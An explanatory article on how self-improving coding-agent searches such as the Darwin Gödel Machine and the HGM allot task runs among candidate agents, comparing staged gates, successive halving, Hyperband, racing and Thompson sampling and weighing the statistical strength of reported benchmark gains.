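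### How other searches set their gates

Weng and colleagues keep the DGM's steps of 10 and 50 tasks on SWE-bench, then run the top two agents on all 500. They don't use a 40% threshold at this point. The full benchmark includes the projects missing from the earlier steps, but only the two finalists are tested on it. They still choose those finalists using the 60 tasks, so an agent whose strength lies in the other ten projects may not be selected.

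Their choice of parents is more exposed to noise than the DGM's. They multiply each agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of similar agents, and always pick the two agents with the highest products. On Polyglot the search uses only the 10-task set, so solving one task by luck adds 10 percentage points to an agent's score.

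Agents that solve more than 40% of the 10 Polyglot tasks go on to the remaining 50, but Weng and colleagues treat the larger set as an unseen test and don't use it to guide the search. This is a good way to reuse a staged design, because it gives an unbiased check on the agents the small set selected. However, the reported scores seem to combine the two sets. Every score on 50 tasks is a multiple of 2%, but the paper reports 88.3% for its own system and 68.3% for its version of the DGM. These match 53 and 41 out of 60, so they probably include the 10 tasks that guided the search. The effect is small, because even if the best agent solved all 10 of those, it still solved 43 of the other 50, or 86%.

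Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve programs for mathematical and computing problems. It tests these programs in stages, which Novikov and colleagues (2025) call an evaluation cascade. The user supplies sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, and a program moves to the next set only if it does well enough on all the earlier ones. A small initial run also filters out faulty programs.

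The DGM's stages get larger but aren't designed to get harder. Ordering tests by difficulty works well when a candidate that fails the easy cases will also fail the hard ones, as is often true of an algorithm that has to handle inputs of increasing size. It is less clearly suited to bug fixing, because a coding agent may fail an easy Django task in a bad run and then solve a harder one. A cascade on SWE-bench would therefore still need enough tasks at each stage to average out the noise.

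### Sixty screening tasks become a benchmark

Later papers adopted the DGM's 60 tasks as a standard test. The HGM paper reported results on them, and so did *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), to make comparisons with the two earlier systems fair and affordable. The 50 tasks of Verified Mini have their own public leaderboard, Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) builds on the HGM and changes the evidence an agent sees when it rewrites its code. In the DGM and the HGM, each rewrite starts from the log of one failed task. The MGM can also show an agent its logs from two different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness, or the log of an agent from another branch of the search that attempted the same task. To get more of these comparisons, it tests agents more often on tasks that at least one agent has already failed. This makes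 the agents' running scores harder to compare, because an agent that happens to get more of these tasks will look worse.

Liu and colleagues gave the HGM and the MGM 200 task runs and 24 new agents each, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That is an average of only eight task runs per agent, including the starting agent. They then compared the final agents on the DGM's task sets:

| Agent | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot, 59 distinct tasks |
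|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% (41 tasks) | 50.8% (30 tasks) |
| HGM's final agent | 73.3% (44 tasks) | 77.9% (46 tasks) |
| MGM's final agent | 78.3% (47 tasks) | 93.2% (55 tasks) |

The task counts were reconstructed from the percentages. The Polyglot scores fit a total of 59 tasks because the DGM's published lists contain the Python exercise "dominoes" twice.

Each task in the SWE-bench set is worth 1.7 points, so the MGM's 5-point lead over the HGM is a difference of three tasks. This would be weak evidence that the MGM's agent is better even in the most favourable case, where it solved every task the HGM's agent solved plus three more. If the two agents were equally good, each of those three tasks would be equally likely to favour either agent, and all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time.

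The MGM's nine-task lead on Polyglot is more convincing. In the least favourable case, its agent solved 13 tasks that the HGM's agent failed, and failed four that the HGM's agent solved. Two equally good agents would split at least that unevenly only about 5% of the time. The MGM's agent also solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark (93.3%). If those include 55 of the 59 tasks in the subset, it solved 155 of the other 166, which is also about 93%, so its high score is not limited to the subset. It is still uncertain whether another run of each search would produce a similar gap, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had few runs and fixed subsets.

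Weng and colleagues base a stronger claim on an even smaller difference. They point out that the weakest of their top five agents on SWE-bench, at 58.3%, beats the best agent from their version of the DGM, at 56.7%. Those scores correspond to 35 and 34 tasks out of 60, a difference of one task.

Two searches can use the same 60 tasks and still test agents differently. The DGM uses the tasks to generate improvements as well as to score agents. It prompts OpenAI's o1 to propose a feature based on the log of a failed task, and the prompt includes that task's hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised particular tests. Liu and colleagues kept the hidden tests out of their search. Both groups chose their final agents using tasks from the same set that supplied the reported score, which tends to inflate that score.

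The DGM's 60-task gate has also become much less useful as a filter since 2025. Liu and colleagues' starting agent already solves 68.3% of the tasks, so almost any child that still works will clear a 40% threshold. The set is more useful for measuring improvement, because the MGM's best agent still fails 13 of the tasks. But an agent that solves 97% of tasks, as the strongest models now do, would fail only about two of the 60, leaving almost no room to measure improvement.

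## How does successive halving decide which candidates to keep testing?

Successive halving tests every candidate a little, drops the worse half, tests the survivors more, and repeats until one candidate is left. Because it compares candidates with one another, it avoids the problem with a fixed pass mark like the DGM's 40%, which stops filtering once ordinary agents can clear it.

The aim is to find the candidate with the highest true solve rate, given a fixed number of candidates and a fixed number of task runs. Statisticians call this best-arm identification, after a gambler trying to find which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. Each candidate is an arm and each task run is a pull. Only the final choice counts, so a bad result during testing does no harm beyond using up a task run.

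Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed the algorithm. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, then applied it to choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that someone has to fix before training a model. With n candidates and a budget of B task runs, it works like this:

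1. Split the budget equally over log₂ n rounds (rounded up). For 64 candidates, that makes six rounds.
2. In each round, split the round's share equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Rank the candidates by measured solve rate and drop the lower half.
4. Stop when one candidate is left.

If S candidates remain in a round, each one gets this many new task runs, rounded down:

r = B / (S × log₂ n)

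With 64 candidates and 1,920 task runs, every round uses 320 of them:

| Round | Candidates | New tasks each | Task runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 5 | 320 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| 5 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 6 | 2 | 160 | 320 |
| Total | | | 1,920 |

Testing all 64 candidates on 160 tasks would take 10,240 task runs, more than five times as many as successive halving. At the DGM's average of $5.83 per task run, it would cost $59,700 instead of $11,200.

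In Jamieson and Talwalkar's version the results accumulate, so the two finalists end up with 315 task runs each. A search could also treat 5, 10, 20 and so on as running totals and run only the extra tasks in each round, which would bring the whole tournament to 1,120 task runs. Every candidate needs at least one task run in the first round, so the tournament needs at least n × log₂ n task runs, or 384 here, as Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024) point out in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*.

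### How often the best candidate is lost

The weak point is the first round, which drops 32 candidates on the strength of five tasks each. Suppose one candidate truly solves 50% of tasks, the other 63 solve 30%, and all results are independent. What happens to the best candidate depends on how many of its five tasks it solves, with ties broken at random:

| Tasks solved out of 5 | Probability | Chance of elimination |
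|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 89% |
| 2 | 31% | 4% |
| 3 or more | 50% | almost 0% |

The best candidate is eliminated in the first round about 18% of the time. If the other 63 candidates solve 40% of tasks instead of 30%, it is eliminated about a third of the time.

Later rounds are less likely to eliminate the 50% candidate because they use more tasks. If each round counts only its new results, the chance of losing it is about 11% in the second round, 4% in the third and 1% in the fourth. Successive halving selects this candidate in the end about 69% of the time. Giving all 64 candidates 30 tasks each and picking the top scorer would use the same 1,920 task runs but find it only about 48% of the time. More than half of halving's failures happen in the first round. Starting with 10 tasks instead of five would cut the chance of losing the candidate in that round from 18% to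 about 11%, but would require 320 more task runs.

### The guarantee

Karnin and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance of choosing the wrong candidate. *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (2023) gives it with its constants:

P(wrong choice) ≤ 3 log₂ n × exp( −B / (8 log₂ n × H) ), where H = max of i / Δᵢ² over i ≥ 2

Here Δᵢ is the gap in true solve rate between the best candidate and the i-th best, and H measures how hard the problem is. The chance of error falls exponentially as the budget grows, and halving all the gaps quadruples the budget needed for the same guarantee. Difficulty depends on the number of rivals as well as their closeness. A single rival 5 points behind gives 2 / 0.05² = 800, while 63 rivals 20 points behind give 64 / 0.2² = 1,600, so by this measure the larger, more distant group makes the problem harder.

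The algorithm doesn't require the gaps as input, but the guarantee assumes that one candidate is strictly the best and that each candidate's results are independent draws with a fixed average. If two candidates tie for first place, H is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee about choosing between them, though in practice either would do.

The formula is also very loose. With 64 candidates, 1,920 task runs and gaps of 20 points, it gives an upper limit of 17.6 on the chance of error, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit drops below 1 only after about 222,000 task runs, although the direct calculation above gives an error rate of about 31% with 1,920. The guarantee is more useful for judging how the budget should grow than for choosing its size.

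A search rarely needs the best candidate. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for returning any candidate within a chosen distance ε of the best. Its measure of difficulty counts only candidates more than ε behind the best, and divides by the number within ε/2 of the best. If eight agents are nearly tied for first, finding one good agent takes much less testing than the original formula suggests.

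In Jamieson and Talwalkar's analysis, successive halving saves runs because it drops clearly bad candidates early. Equal testing has to give every candidate enough runs to separate the best from its closest rival, while halving gives that many only to the last few. In one of their examples, with final scores evenly spaced, the required budget for n candidates grows like 4n log₂ n for halving and n² for equal testing. By these formulas, equal testing needs less than 3 times the budget of halving for 64 candidates, but about 25 times for 1,000.

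### Hyperband and the size of the first cut

Successive halving requires the user to choose how many candidates to start with. With a budget of 1,920 task runs, 64 candidates would start on five tasks each, 32 on 12, and 16 on 30. A larger group is more likely to include an excellent agent, but the first cut is also more likely to remove it. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) calls this the "n versus B/n" problem and addresses it by trying several values of n.

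Hyperband runs a series of halving tournaments with different starting sizes and returns the best candidate from any of them. In the paper's main example, each round keeps a third of the candidates, and no candidate can get more than 81 units of testing. The tournament that eliminates the most candidates starts 81 of them on one unit each. The others start 27 candidates on 3 units, 9 on 9, 6 on 27, and finally 5 on the full 81, with no early elimination. The whole series uses about five times as much testing as one tournament.

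Li and colleagues tested this on a small image-recognition network, where a unit was one pass through the training data. The second-harshest tournament did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to know in advance which tournament to pick. In larger experiments, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. But on two of the three data sets in those experiments, repeating only the harshest tournament did far better than Hyperband, which also runs milder ones as a hedge.

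In those experiments, a half-trained network's score can be misleading because the network will change as training continues. But an agent doesn't change between its fifth task and its sixtieth, so its score on five randomly chosen tasks is noisy but correct on average. As Li and colleagues note, testing on growing subsets of a validation set is the ordinary best-arm problem. For agents, it would make sense to define a unit as several tasks, because one pass-or-fail result can only sort candidates into two groups.

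### Promoting candidates without waiting

Ordinary halving must finish a round before it can drop any candidates. In the example, all 320 task runs in a round can run in parallel, but one slow run delays the next round. Testing in large batches also delays feedback, but this doesn't necessarily make the final choice worse. Koyamada and colleagues proved that, with 64 candidates, splitting the budget into 24 equal batches is enough for halving to make exactly the same choice as it would testing one run at a time.

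*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) describes asynchronous halving, which promotes candidates without waiting for every candidate on a level to finish. Whenever a machine becomes free, the algorithm promotes a candidate that ranks high enough on its current test level or, if there is none, starts a new candidate at the lowest level. If the rule is to promote the top half, the better of the first two candidates moves up as soon as both have scores. The algorithm doesn't need a fixed total number of candidates in advance, so it suits a search that produces agents one at a time.

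Asynchronous successive halving promotes some candidates it shouldn't, since a candidate that beat one weak rival may look poor once 20 more have arrived. Dive into Deep Learning's *Asynchronous Successive Halving* says the harm is usually modest, partly because hyperparameter settings tend to rank similarly from level to level. Rankings are less likely to be that stable for agents with five pass-or-fail results each.

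Asynchronous halving also sets a passing score that depends on how other candidates have done. In *Asynchronous Successive Halving and Hyperband*, a guide to the hyperparameter tuning library Syne Tune, each level keeps a growing list of scores, and a new candidate continues if its score is in the top third. The passing score rises as the scores improve, whereas the DGM's stays fixed at 40%.

A relative mark can promote a broken agent if every other agent on the list is broken too, which is a good reason to keep a minimum requirement such as solving at least one task. The list also includes the scores of early, weak agents, so in a search that is making progress, far more than a third of newcomers could pass. Ranking newcomers only against recent agents would make the rule stricter.

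*Box Thirding* (Hwang and Park, 2026) describes a more gradual way to cut candidates that arrive one at a time when the total budget is unknown. The method compares candidates in threes. The best moves up and gets more tests, the worst is dropped permanently, and the middle one waits, without further tests, to be compared with other middle candidates. One third of candidates move up at the first comparison, one ninth at the second, and so on. These fractions add up to one half, so the method promotes as many candidates as ordinary halving but delays its decision on close cases. On ratings from the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, it chose better captions than earlier methods when the budget was too small to test every caption properly.

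### Racing

Successive halving drops half the candidates even when the differences in score are no larger than chance would produce. Racing methods instead drop a candidate only when a statistical test indicates that it is worse. The best known are F-Race and its successor irace, which engineers use to tune optimisation programs.

In each round of a race, all the remaining candidates attempt one more task, and the method ranks them on each task so far. A Friedman test then checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If so, follow-up comparisons identify which candidates to drop. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the settings recommended for irace, with the first test after five tasks, one more task per round, and a 5% significance level.

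Racing therefore uses few tasks when the differences between candidates are obvious and more when they are not. That could be a drawback with pass-or-fail tasks, where differences take many tasks to become clear. Distinguishing an agent that passes 50% of tasks from one that passes 30%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 93 tasks per agent if their results are independent. A race over the first ten tasks could remove broken agents but would probably keep most of the others, while halving would already have made two cuts after 15 tasks.

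### What changes in an agent search

Successive halving needs all its candidates at the start, but an agent search doesn't have them then. If the search wrote 64 agents before testing any, it would have no scores for choosing parents and couldn't build on early successes.

In an agent search, the scores also affect which candidates appear later. A mediocre agent with a lucky score can become a parent and supply many of the candidates in later rounds. Jamieson and Talwalkar assume that the algorithm cannot influence the results, and they leave the adaptive choice of new candidates to future work. Hyperband's theory assumes that new candidates always come from the same distribution. The original guarantee still applies to a batch of agents the search has already written, because their true solve rates are fixed, but it does not cover the search as a whole.

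Choosing from a library of finished components fits the theory better. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) uses halving to find the best LoRA adapter for each type of task. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a language model, and the pool of adapters doesn't change in response to the scores. Halving reduced the evaluation needed for selection by a factor of more than two compared with evaluating every adapter fully. An agent search also has a fixed pool once it ends, so it could use halving just for the final pick.

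An agent that loses a halving tournament during the search may still be a useful parent. Strict halving might have removed either of the two agents in the DGM's best lineage that scored below their parents. A search can avoid this by using halving only to decide which agents get more task runs and, like the DGM, keeping every working agent in the archive.

Keeping the eliminated candidates brings back the problem of comparing scores from different numbers of tasks, and it also adds a bias. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that halving makes the winner's measured average too high and the other candidates' averages too low. An agent that scores low by chance gets no more tests that could correct its score, while one that scores high by chance keeps being tested. An archive that used these scores without correction would tend to underrate the agents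 it had stopped testing.

### AdaEva: halving within each generation

AdaEva uses successive halving in an evolutionary search by running a separate tournament in each generation. Its candidates are optimisation algorithms written by a language model, not coding agents. They pack items into bins, find short routes between cities, schedule jobs on machines, or search for the best value of a mathematical function. Most of the tests give a graded score, such as the length of a route, so a single test gives more information than a pass or fail would.

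In each tournament, AdaEva tests the current parents and their new offspring on growing subsets of a shared pool of problems, reusing stored results, and drops the weaker candidates until the population is back to its normal size. Nguyen and colleagues built one version with racing and one with halving, though the halving version keeps about 80% of the candidates in each round. On the routing problem, one search system starts with 10 parents and 10 offspring and cuts them to 10 survivors in four rounds, using about 5, 12, 27 and finally all 64 problems.

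The main comparison covered 14 combinations of search system, problem type and language model, with five runs of each. The alternatives to successive halving tested every candidate equally, on one problem, a quarter of the pool, half of it or all of it. All methods had the same evaluation budget, and the researchers compared the resulting algorithms on held-out problems.

Racing had the best average rank in eight combinations and halving in three. The paper reports that racing was in the top two in 13, but its table shows 10, and the higher figure fits only if combinations where either racing or halving was in the top two are counted. Full testing, the usual practice in these systems, came last or second to last in 11 of the 12 combinations that involved packing, routing or scheduling. It gave the most accurate scores but used up the budget on few candidates, while the two AdaEva versions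 examined 2.5 to 10.1 times as many.

Racing lost most clearly on bin packing with a system called EoH, where it came fifth out of six methods with both language models. The candidates ranked in the same order on every problem in that pool, so testing each one on a single problem was enough, but racing used about seven. On the mathematical functions, testing on a single problem was the worst choice. A fixed amount of testing could therefore do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other, and it would be hard to know which in advance.

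AdaEva's settings mattered little on packing, routing and scheduling, but much more on the functions. There, keeping two thirds of the candidates per round instead of 80% improved the halving version's results by about 8%. Two changes each made the racing version about 15% worse: replacing the Friedman test with a t-test, and telling the language model in the prompt that scores might come from only part of the pool.

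The budgets in these comparisons cover only evaluations, not the cost of having a language model write the extra candidates. For coding agents on SWE-bench, that cost is fairly small, since writing an agent costs roughly as much as one task run. Including it would add about 3% to the cost of the 64-candidate tournament, which averages 30 task runs per candidate, and about 14% if the average fell to seven. On Polyglot, where writing an agent can cost more than testing it, writing the extra candidates could easily cost more than the halving saved.

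## What if every single task run is allotted separately?

Successive halving needs a batch of candidates before it can start, but the HGM can start with one agent. At each step, the HGM chooses between writing a new agent and running an existing one on one more task, so it has no rounds, stages or quotas.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues designed it to address a weakness they saw in the DGM and in SICA, which tests each new agent on the whole task set. In both systems, a new agent gets every task run until its quota is used up. It can fail nine tasks in a row and still get a tenth, while an older agent that has solved some of its tasks has to wait.

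In the DGM, that tenth task costs only about $6. The DGM wastes more when a weak agent solves one of its first 10 tasks, which shows that it can still edit code. The DGM then runs it on 50 more tasks, for about $290, even if the archive already holds agents that solve half of their tasks. SICA would run the same agent on all 60 tasks regardless of its early results.

### When to create an agent

The HGM creates a new agent whenever

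N^α ≥ m, with α = 0.6

where N is the number of task runs so far and m is the number of agents. Otherwise it tests an existing agent. The rule comes from work on bandit problems with infinitely many arms, where a gambler has to choose between learning more about familiar slot machines and trying new ones.

A search with 800 task runs ends with about 800^0.6, or 55, agents and an average of 15 task runs each. New agents arrive more slowly as the search goes on. With 10 agents in the archive, the next one comes after about eight more task runs, and with 50 it comes after about 23. Ten times the budget yields only four times as many agents, so a search with 8,000 task runs would end with about 220 agents and an average of 36 task runs each. The formula also matches the 24 new agents that Liu and colleagues report from 200 task runs of HGM.

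### Which agent to test

The HGM counts each agent's successes, s, and failures, f. These counts define the probability distribution Beta(1+s, 1+f), which describes how plausible each possible true solve rate is, given the results. For an agent with no results, the distribution is flat from 0 to 100%. For one that has solved 6 of 10 tasks, it peaks at 60%. For one that has solved 36 of 60, the peak is still at 60% but much narrower.

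To choose an agent to test, the HGM draws one random number from each agent's distribution and gives a task to the agent with the highest number. This method, called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. Agents with good results usually get the highest number, but an agent with few results sometimes does because its distribution is wide.

The table shows how quickly a new agent's chance of getting the next run falls if it keeps failing. The only other agent in this example is an older one that has solved 6 of 10 tasks.

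| New agent's results | Chance of the higher draw |
|---|---|
| None yet | 42% |
| 1 failure | 19% |
| 2 failures | 10% |
| 3 failures | 5% |
| 9 failures | 0.3% |

A failing agent stays in the archive and can still win a later draw, whereas successive halving would drop it permanently. In practice that may take a long time, because its draw has to beat those of dozens of other agents. Bad luck alone can cause this delay, since an agent with a true solve rate of 50% fails its first three tasks one time in eight.

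The flat starting distribution has an average of 50%, so how soon HGM tests a newcomer depends on how well existing agents score on the benchmark. If a typical agent has solved 4 of 20 tasks, a newcomer draws higher than it 77% of the time, and HGM will test the newcomer almost at once. If the existing agent has solved 58 of 60, the newcomer draws higher only 5% of the time. With today's strongest models on SWE-bench Verified, HGM could therefore leave good new agents untested for a long time.

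The draws also become less random as the budget runs out. The full rule multiplies both parameters by τ = B/b, where B is the total budget and b is what remains:

Beta(τ(1+s), τ(1+f))

This leaves the average unchanged but narrows the distribution. For an agent that has solved 6 of 10 tasks, the standard deviation falls from 14 percentage points at the start to 4.5 when a tenth of the budget remains. The late search therefore concentrates on the agents that already look best, even though the evidence for them is no stronger.

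Other systems have adapted the method. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob and colleagues use Student-t distributions for tasks with graded scores between 0 and 1, which don't fit a count of successes and failures. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) adapts the method for research agents that keep hitting the same error. The agent goes back to the point where the error first appeared and uses Thompson sampling to choose among the alternative versions of its code there.

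### Which agent to return

When the budget is gone, the HGM returns the agent whose distribution has the highest ε-th percentile, with ε set to 1. The first percentile is a pessimistic estimate, since the true rate has a 99% chance of being higher:

returned agent = argmax over agents of Q₀.₀₁(1+s, 1+f)

Here Q₀.₀₁ is the first percentile of the Beta distribution. The paper's formula uses the cumulative distribution instead, but a percentile requires its inverse. In a blog post about their own system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues call this kind of choice "deliberately cautious". The table shows how using the first percentile affects a few records.

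| Tasks solved | Measured solve rate | First percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 43% |
| 40 of 60 | 67% | 52% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 53% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 66% |

The rule ranks an agent that succeeded in 40 of 60 task runs above one that succeeded in 8 of 10, as it should, because eight successes in ten are weak evidence of a high solve rate. But it is less cautious than this suggests, since it ranks 9 of 10 slightly above 40 of 60, and 10 of 10 far above it. This usually does little harm, because an agent with such a good start soon gets more task runs. It matters mainly for agents created near the end of the search, which may not get them.

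### Choosing parents by their descendants

When the HGM chooses a parent, it pools the agent's results with those of all its descendants, because an agent with an ordinary score may still produce excellent descendants. Pooling also reduces noise. If an agent has only 10 task runs, its success rate has a standard error of about 15 points, but if its descendants add 35 runs, the standard error of the pooled rate falls to about 7 points.

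HGM also chooses the parent by Thompson sampling, but uses the pooled successes and failures instead of the agent's own. The best descendants contribute more results to the pool because HGM tests them more often. A new agent without children gains nothing from pooling, so its chance of becoming a parent still depends on a few results.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the pooled rate predicts the best score among an agent's descendants. To avoid circularity, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing that best descendant. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, which both rely on the agent's own score. These correlations give more weight to predictions based on more task runs. Without that weighting, the gap nearly closes on SWE-bench, where the correlations are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41 in the same order, but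 widens on Polyglot, where they are 0.87, 0.27 and 0.36. Each correlation also appears to come from the method's own search, so the methods were compared on different sets of agents.

### Results at 800 task runs

Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting agent in their comparison at 800 task runs. The SWE-bench tasks are the same 60 that the DGM used. The numbers of tasks solved are calculated from the percentages, which on Polyglot are consistent with a set of 59 tasks.

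| | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% (24 tasks) | – | 20.3% (12 tasks) | – |
| SICA | 50.0% (30 tasks) | stopped early | 25.4% (15 tasks) | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% (32 tasks) | 1,231 | 27.1% (16 tasks) | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% (34 tasks) | 517 | 30.5% (18 tasks) | 347 |

The HGM's agent beats the DGM's by only two tasks on each benchmark. Even if the agents differed only on those two tasks, one of two equally good agents would lead by two half the time. The HGM's saving in CPU-hours is much larger, 2.4 times on SWE-bench and 6.9 times on Polyglot, and is the firmer result.

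A later replication supports this reading. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the DGM and the HGM three times each with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using about 800 task runs per search on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The DGM's final agents averaged 86.7% and the HGM's 88.3%, a difference of one task. Each method's three scores spanned about 3 to 4 points, and the two ranges overlapped. The DGM was ahead by one task, 50.0% to 48.3%, when each method was run once with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. But the HGM finished much sooner with both models, taking 15.7 hours with DeepSeek and 19.7 with Qwen, compared with 43.2 and 48.3 for the DGM.

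The saving in money was smaller. The DeepSeek searches cost about $30 with the HGM and $45 with the DGM, and the Qwen searches cost $90 and $125. Both methods used about the same number of task runs, so there was no reason to expect a large difference. The HGM also produced more agents for the money. Based on the hourly rates that Ren and colleagues report, it attempted about 59 rewrites in a DeepSeek search, compared with about 25 for the DGM.

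Most of the time saved probably comes from keeping the processors busy. A parallel version of the HGM starts a new step on each processor as soon as the last one finishes, while a search that tests one child at a time has to wait for its slowest task. On Polyglot, the DGM's 2,385 CPU-hours come to about three hours per task run, although Wang and colleagues stopped every agent after one hour. If each run used one processor, about two thirds of that time was idle. SICA has the most rigid quota of the three but needed a quarter of the DGM's time on Polyglot, which also suggests that quotas aren't the main cause of the delay.

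A DGM that worked on several children at once could therefore recover some of the difference. Ren and colleagues' times also depend on such settings. Their DGM wrote one child at a time and ran up to eight tasks in parallel, while their HGM had 20 workers for both writing children and running tasks. They warn that the ratios apply to these configurations.

SICA's best agent on SWE-bench solved only two fewer tasks than the DGM's, even though SICA completed little testing. Testing every agent on all 60 tasks would allow only about 13 agents in 800 task runs, and SICA stopped making progress after 360 runs, or about six agents. It stopped because it gives the agent doing the rewriting the whole history of the search, and the prompt had outgrown the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can read.

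### A longer search and its transfer

Wang and colleagues also ran the HGM for 8,000 task runs on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 mini to attempt them. They removed the file-editing tool from the starting agent, leaving only the command line, and raised the time limit from one hour to five so that slow but strong agents would not fail early. The solve rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, or by 41 tasks. Run-to-run noise alone can't explain a gain that large, but the search had used the same 500 tasks to choose the agent.

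A fairer test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues removed the 93 that also appear in SWE-bench Verified, leaving 207 that the search had never used. The starting agent scored 34.8% on these tasks and the HGM's agent scored 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points. The standard error of such a difference is about 3.3 points, based on the median run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, scaled to 207 tasks. So the agent probably improved on unseen tasks, but by an uncertain amount.

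The paper's title claims "human-level" agent development, based on comparisons with SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold. With GPT-5 mini in both, the HGM's agent solved 83 of the 207 unseen tasks and SWE-agent solved 82. With GPT-5, the HGM's agent solved 101, while SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, then the highest-ranked system on the leaderboard, solved 100. The second comparison changes the model as well as the scaffold, so it is weak evidence about which scaffold is better. On SWE-bench-Live Lite, a benchmark of more recent issues, the HGM's agent scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, ahead of the previous best of 24.7%.

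Shorter HGM searches have transferred less well to other benchmarks. In Ren and colleagues' DeepSeek runs, HGM added 28.3 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks it searched on, but only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.7 on Polyglot. Liu and colleagues ran HGM on Polyglot. The resulting agent scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, down from 16.7% for the starting agent, and 43.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 41.7%. The 8,000-run search had the advantage of drawing on far more tasks and of being tested on SWE-bench Lite, which closely resembles the benchmark it searched on.

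The HGM's agents transfer better to other models. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek models in a scaffold that the HGM had developed with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score on those tasks rose from 50.0% to 60.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 45.0% to 70.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The search had used these same tasks, so the gains are evidence only of transfer between models.

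### Quick results arrive first

Running tasks in parallel introduces a bias, because agents tend to finish easy tasks before hard ones. Suppose an agent starts ten tasks at once, solves five easy ones within ten minutes, and spends an hour failing the other five. For most of that hour, its record is five out of five. Thompson sampling would then choose it over an agent with 6 successes out of 10 about 93% of the time, even though it will finish with only 5 out of 10.

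Wang and colleagues saw this in their experiments. Many agents succeeded on their first ten recorded tasks, and their scores then dropped quickly as more results came in. They report that the effect was barely visible after more than 50 task runs per agent. But in a search with 800 task runs, the average agent gets 15 and at most 16 agents could reach 50, so most agents in the archive stay in the range where the bias is strong.

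The error partly corrects itself, since an agent with a high early score is tested more and its slow failures eventually arrive. Until then, the search uses task runs on overrated new agents. The final choice can also be wrong if the budget runs out while slow tasks are still running, because an agent with only ten quick successes recorded would rank above one with 40 successes in 60 runs. A search could avoid the bias by counting an agent's results only when all the tasks started together have finished, but it would then have to make other decisions without the results that had already arrived.

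Running in parallel causes a different problem at the start, because the first few children to finish would receive all the tests. To prevent this, HGM begins by having the starting agent write five children in parallel.

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, point to another source of misleading scores. The HGM picks tasks at random for each agent, so an agent that draws easy tasks looks better than it is. Unlike the completion-time bias, this error can favour any agent, and it would remain even if the search ran one task at a time.

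### Letting the search revise its own rule

HGM's exponent of 0.6 and its schedule for narrowing the draws are fixed before the search begins. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model decide how much testing each candidate gets, following a written strategy that the model revises during the search. The model can discard a candidate, test it fully or, where a test that uses fewer resources exists, run that first.

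Occasionally, the model proposes a new strategy. The system then waits for candidates on which the old and new strategies disagree, and runs every test that either strategy requires. It adopts the new strategy if that strategy misses fewer record-breaking candidates or, if the two tie, needs fewer full tests. The trial ends after two disagreements that led to a full test, so a lucky result could easily decide it.

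A model that discards candidates without testing them gets no data on which of them were good, so EvoAlloc fully tests 30% of those it would have rejected. Thompson sampling also retests an agent with a poor record when the agent happens to draw a high number, but this happens very rarely for an agent with many failures.

Dai and colleagues tested EvoAlloc on packing circles into a square and on designing question-answering programs for 30 AIME mathematics problems, with five runs of each task. The partial test for the AIME task used the first eight problems. EvoAlloc matched the baseline's final scores with 59 to 82% fewer full tests, and its final scores were 8.7 to 12.0% higher with the same number of full tests. Neither task involves coding agents that rewrite themselves, and circle packing has none of the noise that makes those agents hard to score.

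## Which tasks should candidates share, and how much budget should the final choice get?

The HGM draws tasks at random for each agent, so two agents with ten task runs each have attempted mostly different tasks. Giving both the same tasks removes much of the luck from the comparison without adding task runs. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. Its method, EvalAlloc, tests most candidates on a small shared set of tasks on which candidates' results differ, and reserves over a third of its task runs for choosing the winner. EvalAlloc is a different method from EvoAlloc, which is by Dai and colleagues.

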